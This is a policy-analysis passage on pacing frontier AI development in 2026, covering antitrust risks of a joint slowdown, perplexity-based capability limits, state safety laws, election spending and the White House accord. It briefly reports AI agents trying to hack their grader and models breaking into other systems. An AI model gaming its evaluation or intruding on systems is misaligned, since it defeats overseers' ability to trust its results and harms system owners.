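1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
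2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, and it could also block training or internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve the capabilities of future models. An agency could lengthen the wait.
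5. **Pacing the frontier.** An agency would stop companies from training or deploying models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

In *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, Parekh (2026) points out that the second and fifth principles together come close to a license to train. He considers this the essay's most far-reaching idea and the one that got the least attention.

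The proposed waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Amodei regards this as a matter of degree. Companies have used AI for years to filter data and speed up their chips. In the most extreme case, a model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding, and that successor would build the next one. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to go that far.

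A 90-day wait delays progress by less than 90 days, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. In a 90-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 60 days with the new model, so it loses 30 days. In general, if the new model multiplies the speed of research by *s*, a wait of *W* days delays progress by *W*(1 − 1/*s*) days. The delay grows as models become more useful for research, which is when Amodei most wants to slow them down.

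Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much such measures would slow AI development. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used to calibrate his race model. A 60- to 90-day wait on every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Applying Anthropic's 14-day wait to every improvement instead would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Postponing the training run would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All these figures are medians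 of very wide ranges.

The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the race to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver should stop the car. He first took Amodei to be proposing to slow to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he revised that to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

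Amodei considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable, and he believes that with the right choices the risks can become very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international deal. They propose different remedies because they disagree about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. A delay of a few months would provide a useful share of the time needed if a year or two of extra research is enough, but very little of it if the problem takes decades.

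Amodei also argues that small steps a company takes alone spread to other companies. He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the game between Alder and Birch, recruits who care about safety raise the payoff for being careful. OpenAI adopted embedded evaluators two months after Anthropic promised them, which fits this account, although a White House accord had by then called for similar steps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set this example, which leads others to race as well as to copy its precautions. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that the example works best when it comes from the leading company, but that being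 ahead also accelerates the field.

### Why going slower together may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements between companies "in restraint of trade". An agreement to slow down could be one. Suppose two AI companies, Alder and Birch, each release a better model every six months because they fear losing customers to each other. They then agree to release one every twelve months instead and leave their subscription prices alone. Their customers now pay the same for older models, which is much like a price rise. Neither company has to worry that the other will win those customers with a better model.

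Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, without considering any justification. Lawyers call these agreements illegal per se. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Safety standards usually get this gentler treatment. If ladder makers agree on a load test, buyers can compare ladders more easily and the makers still compete on price and design. But companies can use a standard to keep out a rival. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, packed a meeting of the association that writes a widely used electrical code and voted down a plastic alternative. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that writing a private safety code did not make the steel conduit makers immune from antitrust law.

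A joint pause is harder to defend than a load test because it keeps products off the market. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might treat it as a limit on output and condemn it without hearing the case for safety. Under the rule of reason, the court would hear that case, but it could still fail. An association of engineers once banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers couldn't defend their ban by arguing that competition was harmful in their industry. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient about AI, since the danger is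 catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides independently whether to stop, the risk is low, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct pact, but one company's failed test still holds back other companies' products. If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, the risk is high.

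Companies can trust one another's promises more when they write them down, notify one another, allow inspections and punish cheating, but each of these steps would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

Four consumers sued in a federal court in California on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly. The four pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent everyone in the country who does. They are asking for triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement. If the court found that 50 million subscribers had each lost $10 of value, for example, the companies would owe $1.5 billion.

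*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes the plaintiffs' claim that the companies made the deal entirely "in public". The plaintiffs cite no leaked emails or secret meetings. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance. They also use Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

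The suit's main weakness is that nobody committed in the public replies to holding back a particular model for a particular time. Rivals often act alike without an agreement, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to offer facts that point to one. A remark by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, may help the plaintiffs more than the essay does. He said that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. That work is probably defensible if the companies were only comparing safety tests, but it may not be if they discussed when to release models. The case is less than three months old and class actions like it usually take years, so the companies will have to decide how closely to cooperate long before a court rules on what is legal.

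The plaintiffs oppose companies settling the pace of AI development among themselves. They accept that a company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask Congress for rules or even an antitrust exemption. They don't claim that AI is safe. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said it "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies control its safety (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

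Amodei had asked the government to mediate talks between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman refused to wait for an exemption, but the two positions conflict less than they seem to because they concern different kinds of action. Altman wanted to begin the kind of work a company can do alone, such as admitting evaluators, delaying a model or publishing its test results. Amodei thought a waiver was needed for a common limit on speed, which requires the companies to agree.

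Congress seems unlikely to grant an antitrust exemption soon. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would exempt the most powerful companies in history from antitrust law, because they could collude and stifle competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

Fear of a lawsuit can also prevent cooperation that limits competition much less than a pause would. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) examined joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources, and warned that antitrust risk might deter companies even from cooperation that clearly benefits the public. He later suggested in Lawfare that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance promising to judge good-faith safety research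 under the rule of reason. The two agencies have since opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors.

A law that required companies to stop at certain levels of capability would mostly remove the antitrust problem. If an agency sets the limit, the companies don't have to agree on one, so they don't need a waiver. Amodei's fifth principle would work this way.

### What to limit

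Any limit on the pace of AI has to be based on something measurable. In September, Amodei suggested that a regulator could either cap the computing power that companies use for research on new capabilities or block models that reach a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. By November he preferred the threshold, because it rewards a company for making its models safer, while a cap slows careful and careless companies equally.

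Lifland prefers a cap on computing power. A threshold requires somebody to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and he thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to prevent constant disputes over those judgments. Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can assess safeguards. But a cap would have to tighten over time, because better methods let companies do more with the same chips.

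On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit. They wrote in OpenAI's announcement that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". AI companies would agree on a limit, show that their safeguards were adequate before passing it, and then move to the next one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested using perplexity as the yardstick, an idea that came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

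Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each new word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. (In practice it predicts tokens, which can be parts of words.) If it gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … , *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*).

Suppose the passage has three words and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as in a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a model that gave each word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1. A limit might therefore forbid companies to train any model whose perplexity on an agreed text is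 below, say, 2.5 until they have shown that their safeguards are adequate.

A perplexity limit is attractive because any company can easily calculate this single number. Perplexity also usually falls smoothly as developers train larger models on more data, so regulators could tell when developers were nearing the limit. Climate negotiators set their targets in degrees, but AI has lacked an agreed unit, and this proposal is a serious attempt to supply one.

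It is an odd way to compare AI with people, though, because people rarely do next-token prediction. Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that people were already worse at it than fairly small language models, so companies would have to decide how far beyond human performance is too far.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He knows the measure well because he led a 2020 study of how prediction improves as models grow. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

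Two models can have the same perplexity, meaning they predict text equally well, even if only one has also practiced thousands of programming tasks and can work alone for a day. A company could also make a model slightly worse at predicting the test passages without making it worse at anything that matters. And if predicting text better is forbidden but practicing tasks is not, companies will focus on training models through practice tasks. This could make models more dangerous, because training that rewards high scores can also teach a model to cheat to get them, and in July OpenAI's agents tried to hack their grader.

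The choice of measure can also favor one company over another. Suppose Alder's best model has a perplexity of 4 and is excellent at long tasks, while Birch's has a perplexity of 3 and is mediocre at them. A rule that perplexity may not fall below 3.5 would stop Birch and let Alder continue. Alder would be the one stopped if the limit were instead on the length of tasks a model can complete. Both companies may want to slow down, yet each has reason to prefer the measure that restrains the other. Combining several measures would be fairer and harder to game, but much less simple than using perplexity alone.

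### What the executives control

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, asks why such a small number of decision makers cannot simply agree. Her question is a good one, because the climate talks involve nearly two hundred governments, whereas the leaders of four companies endorsed Amodei's essay before the day was over. Grace has long thought that people give up on slowing AI too quickly. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she listed technologies that people had held back despite their apparent value, such as human cloning.

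The executives do control when to train a model, when to release it, and how much computing power goes to safety research. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic has postponed a training run. Each could announce a longer delay and see whether the others respond. This carries little antitrust risk if nobody makes a deal, and embedded evaluators would give each company a better idea of what the others are doing. Investors may tolerate more of this than executives suggest. Anthropic has now sold shares to the public, and the price rose about 8% on the morning Amodei announced its 14-day wait, according to Parekh. This is weak evidence that investors would accept a longer delay, since it reflects one morning's trading and a 14-day wait costs the company little.

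But it is much easier to agree to slow down than to agree on how much. The executives can't change antitrust law, and President Trump has rejected their calls for regulation. Hassabis is chief scientist, not chief executive, of Google's parent company, Alphabet, so his endorsement doesn't commit the company. Meta's leaders did not join the others on September 12. No American executive can speak for the Chinese companies, whose progress limits how long the Americans can slow down without losing their lead. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Associated Press that a slowdown was possible "in theory" but that the necessary cooperation between companies and countries was "highly unrealistic" at present.

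The answer to Grace's question therefore depends on how long the slowdown needs to be. If a few weeks or months would be enough, she is largely right, and the executives could do more than they have. If Lifland is right that safety requires many years, the governments of the United States and China would also have to agree, so it helps much less that there are only a few companies.

### Who should set the limit

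Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to a few executives making such an agreement at all. He said that under Amodei's plan, a handful of powerful companies in one country would set shared standards and decide how fast the technology should advance. If AI matters as much as they claim, he argued, a small group with aligned commercial interests should not write its rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez has his own commercial interest because Cohere competes with these companies, but smaller competitors are also the most likely to notice a standard that would keep them out.

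Karpf accepts that Amodei may be sincere but thinks this doesn't matter, because a company's moral concerns and financial interests will diverge, and when they do, nobody can rely on the company to act against its financial interests. As evidence, he noted in September that Amodei's worry had led him to call for a slowdown but not to delay Anthropic's sale of shares, which has since gone ahead.

The companies reply that they don't want the final say. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. Under his November principles, a government agency would make the decisions. He adds that states should be able to pass stricter laws and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. OpenAI has also said that democratic governments should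 determine the rules. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, added that voters and legislators can't decide on the pace unless companies tell them more about how they train and use their models.

An agency's power to halt a training run answers much of Karpf's objection to Anthropic's plan, because it is the kind of penalty he found missing in September. It is a weaker answer for OpenAI because Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on the limits, and Parekh points out that their proposal gives government no role and includes no means of enforcement. If the companies choose the measure, set the limit and judge whether their own safeguards are adequate, they keep the final say, whatever they write about democracy.

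Neither plan fully answers Gomez. An American agency would be more accountable than a private agreement, but only to Americans. A Canadian company that sells in the United States would have to follow rules no Canadian had voted on, and people everywhere would bear the risk if those rules were too weak. Until Congress creates such an agency, American companies will keep making these decisions themselves.

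## The fight over AI safety law in the United States

Congress has not created an agency that could halt a dangerous model, so American law on frontier AI safety comes from the states. The first major attempt was California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage.

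The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group, co-sponsored the bill, and Elon Musk and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several Democrats in Congress. To win votes, and partly at Anthropic's request, Wiener dropped a planned state agency for frontier models, the criminal penalties for lying to it, and most of the state's power to seek fines before any harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it regulated only the largest models, when small, specialized ones could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

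Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53. Large developers must now publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. They may not punish employees who warn of a catastrophic risk. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it. Wiener had left out the first bill's ban on releasing dangerous models, and he dropped an earlier draft's requirement for outside audits from 2030.

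New York also weakened its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and Andreessen Horowitz and technology trade groups fought it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators had agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the result. The law takes effect in January 2027.

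| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | $100 million to train a model | $500 million in yearly revenue | $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Largest fine | 30% of the model's computing cost | $1 million | $3 million |

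Illinois followed in early 2026 with SB 315. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, lists it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation that Anthropic helped pass. He explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He now considers the risks clear enough for binding rules.

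Opponents of these bills therefore succeeded in removing any power to stop a model. The remaining requirements are close to what the companies had promised in Seoul, except that a company can no longer decide to publish nothing, and California can fine one that breaks its own framework. But each company writes that framework and can revise it, so a company that fears a careless rival can legally lower its own standards.

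### Overriding the states

There are two main arguments for pre-emption, a federal law that overrides state laws. A developer trains one model and sells it in every state, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for the whole country. Fifty different sets of paperwork would also burden small companies most. Opponents reply that Congress has no safety law to replace the state laws, so pre-emption alone would leave companies with no rules.

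In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Republican leaders were seeking support for similar language by November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025), but that effort also failed. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the laws remain in force unless Congress or a court overrides them.

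The proposals of 2026 offered safety rules in exchange for limits on state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

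Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft bill would give AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions) and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state AI laws. Two years after Newsom's veto, a bill again included the power to stop a model, which California and New York had both given up. The Senate draft was one of dozens of AI bills before Congress that month, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

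Congress had passed neither an override nor a federal standard by early December 2026. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight may follow.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides of this dispute spent heavily on the congressional elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates. The larger network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna,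 are also among its biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic has given millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that none of the money goes to elections. Each network has one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats.

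Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act. When he ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, the two networks spent $21.3 million on his race, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. Stan's later count is slightly higher, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him and about $15 million from Public First for him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore kept Bores out of Congress without getting an opponent of AI safety laws in his place. Other legislators may still take his defeat as a warning that writing an AI law can bring millions of dollars of advertising against them.

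After that the networks became more cautious. By late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future put most of its money into safe seats, where a donation can win a legislator's gratitude but hardly affects who is elected. It also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

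The biggest bet on a competitive race was the $4.8 million that groups linked to Leading the Future spent for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the AI money behind Graham at nearly $4.1 million. Public First had mixed results. It spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado who lost his seat, but a Republican it had backed in an Alabama primary lost in November.

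These results are weak evidence about whether voters want AI safety laws. Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, but Democrats won Congress that year. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) finds that opposition to data centers influenced important races. But people may vote against a data center because they worry about electricity prices or jobs, and stopping its construction does not make any company test a model more carefully.

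AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. By August, Anthropic alone was taking in that much every eleven hours, so the companies can easily afford to try again. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### From a rejected pause to a voluntary accord

Trump had softened one federal safety measure before the September call to slow down. In May he canceled the signing of an order that asked companies to give the government early access to new frontier models. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to endanger that lead (Fortune, 2026). The order he signed in June kept the arrangement voluntary. It also cut the review period from 90 days to 30 after objections from the industry and David Sacks, according to PPC Land.

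He rejected the executives' September appeal for similar reasons. On September 29 he vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to outdo the Industrial Revolution. The same day, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's name for AI, with six executives: Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

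1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

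The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord acknowledges that lawmakers may eventually turn these measures into law, but it creates no legal requirement, sets no penalty and does not limit how fast a company may develop AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company, months before its models started breaking into other systems. The first two layers of the accord give such warnings a formal route, but executives could still ignore them.

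The government set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to follow up. When it started work in October, it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On December 3 it agreed on the first dates with the six companies:

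- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance, in the words of the White House statement that The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes.

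Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone outside had examined a model. Outside certifiers with little power to punish anyone made no clear difference to the chemical industry's Responsible Care program.

The accord has broader support than stricter proposals. Meta refused to sign the European code and did not join the September endorsements of a slower pace, but it signed the accord. Zuckerberg and Amodei could both sign it because it left open the questions they disagree about, including who may stop a release.

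### The regulatory capture charge

Sacks accuses Amodei of using fear of AI to win strict rules that Anthropic can easily follow and its competitors cannot. A large company can profit in this way from a law that appears to restrain it. Suppose a safety law costs any AI developer $20 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion, but 40% for a start-up that takes in $50 million. If the start-up and others like it close, and the large company's sales rise by 1% as a result, it takes in $400 million more for a cost of $20 million.

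Sacks also objects to any agency that must approve models before release, which he calls "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans wait for driver's licenses. He expects long queues for testing and a disadvantage against China, which would not adopt the same limits. Kahn (2026) answers in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that restaurants and car makers compete despite safety rules, though he grants that large restaurant chains probably find the rules easier to follow. He adds that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labeling AI-generated content.

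In August Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. He pointed to the $500 million threshold in SB 53 and said Anthropic had objected that SB 1047's threshold was too low. He also wants any slowdown to apply only to the very best models, so that companies that are catching up can continue. With a $500 million exemption, the start-up in the example above pays nothing, so the large company bears the cost without gaining the extra sales. A company just over the threshold would still pay about 4% of its revenue, eighty times the large company's share, so the exemption protects start-ups better than mid-sized challengers.

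But the more completely a law exempts small companies, the more danger it leaves unregulated. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because small models might be dangerous too. And a challenger that keeps developing AI while the leading companies wait will eventually have models as powerful as theirs. If Amodei's rules never covered that challenger, they would meet Sacks's objection but fail as safety rules. Amodei seems to intend them to cover the challenger once it catches up, but that would make them harder to distinguish from a barrier to new competition at the frontier.

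Who opposed these laws is better evidence than anyone's stated motives. If SB 1047 had been a good way to keep out small competitors, Google, Meta and OpenAI should have supported it, but all three opposed it. Anthropic may have gained a little from SB 53, because it had published a safety framework in 2023 and rivals with weaker ones had more work to do. Exempting companies below a revenue threshold would not remove that advantage, since those rivals are also large. But writing a framework costs companies of this size a trivial amount.

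Companies can also have a selfish reason other than capture to want regulation. Those that race reluctantly, like the companies in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, gain from rules that bind them all. They would want to restrain their closest rivals, while companies seeking protection would want to burden smaller companies. Anthropic's proposals, at least as Amodei describes them, fit the first motive better. The charge of capture is therefore weak against the state laws that have passed. It is more serious against an agency with discretion to approve models, because large companies can afford to wait for approval and to lobby the people who grant it.

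### Open models and divided interests

AI companies do not lobby as one industry, and a dispute in July 2026 showed how differently regulation would affect them. On July 24, companies organized by Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter against restricting open-weight models. It eventually had 235 signers, including Nvidia, Amazon, the start-up investor Y Combinator and later OpenAI, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signers argued that outsiders can study an open model and fix its weaknesses, while relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves a critical technology to a few providers.

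They also defended distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it replied that it had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, but warned that people could use them for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that authoritarian governments might build models stronger than American ones. It asked for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

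Each position suits the business of the company that holds it. Nvidia sells chips to developers of every kind, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers that customers can use to run open models. Start-ups can build products on free models instead of paying Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and distillation lets a competitor copy some of their abilities cheaply. These interests don't make either side wrong about safety. But even if everyone agreed on the danger, a rule against releasing dangerous weights would hurt the business of Nvidia and the start-ups and not that of Anthropic.

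OpenAI shows how far one company's interests can diverge. It signed the letter on open weights and, four days after the letter appeared, endorsed the employees' statement on pacing. Brockman helped pay for the campaign against Bores, signed the White House accord, and in November joined Altman in proposing limits on superintelligence. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a person can want both one national standard and limits, but a legislator who asks what OpenAI wants could get several answers.

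### Who loses from a safety law

Free riding does not seem to be the main obstacle to state safety laws. If it were, large developers should have welcomed these laws, which bind every large company that sells in the state and so prevent any of them from taking advantage of another's caution. Several lobbied against rules that required little more than they had already promised, and investors financed a network that wants to override those rules. Competition with China doesn't explain this opposition well, because publishing a safety framework barely slows a company down. California acted first, and New York and Illinois followed, even though free riding also gives each state a reason to wait for others, because safer models protect people everywhere.

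The dispute looks much more like distributive conflict than free riding, as climate policy does to some political scientists. Frontier companies, chipmakers and start-ups would each lose from different rules. They are also fighting over who decides, since a federal override would move power from legislators in Sacramento and Albany, where companies have lost some votes, to Congress. Free riding matters more for measures that cause significant delays. An American company that waits 90 days to use its newest model for research gives an unregulated Chinese rival a chance to gain ground, and Trump fears losing the lead in this way.

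A trade might settle a conflict over who pays and who decides. The June and September drafts proposed giving the industry a single national rulebook and the public either audits or a power to block dangerous models. In June, House Democrats thought this trade required them to give up too much. From January they will control which bills reach Trump, but he can veto them, so each side needs the other's support. The state laws remain until the two sides agree, which gives the companies that most dislike those laws a reason to accept stricter federal rules than they would have wanted in 2024.

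## Summits, declarations and talks between the United States and China

An American law can't slow down a Chinese company, so a worldwide limit on AI needs the consent of other governments. Governments have been meeting about AI since 2023 and have found it much easier to sign declarations than to accept limits.

### From Bletchley Park to the Paris Call

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England. All of them, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to keep meeting and to support a shared review of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report, but they accepted no limits on their own companies.

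At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leaders named innovation and inclusion as goals alongside safety. Companies made their promises about safety frameworks there, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out which levels of AI risk would be severe. China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement.

France used its February 2025 AI Action Summit to attract investment. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The statement dealt mostly with access, jobs, energy use and competition, and hardly at all with catastrophic risks.

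The United States and Britain both declined to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and warned other governments against AI partnerships with authoritarian regimes. The British government said it agreed with much of the statement, but that the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address national security. Stronger language on governance might have won over Britain, but it would have made the United States even less likely to sign.

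In February 2026 the summit moved to New Delhi and focused mainly on what AI could do for poorer countries and how they would get access to it. More than eighty countries, this time including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration of voluntary commitments.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026, returning to the subject of the Bletchley Park summit. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

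| Meeting or text | Main subject | Who signed | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Catastrophic risk | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No leading AI country |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, 2025 | Growth, access and sustainability | About 60 countries | US and Britain |
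| New Delhi, 2026 | Inclusion and development | More than 80 countries | No leading AI country |
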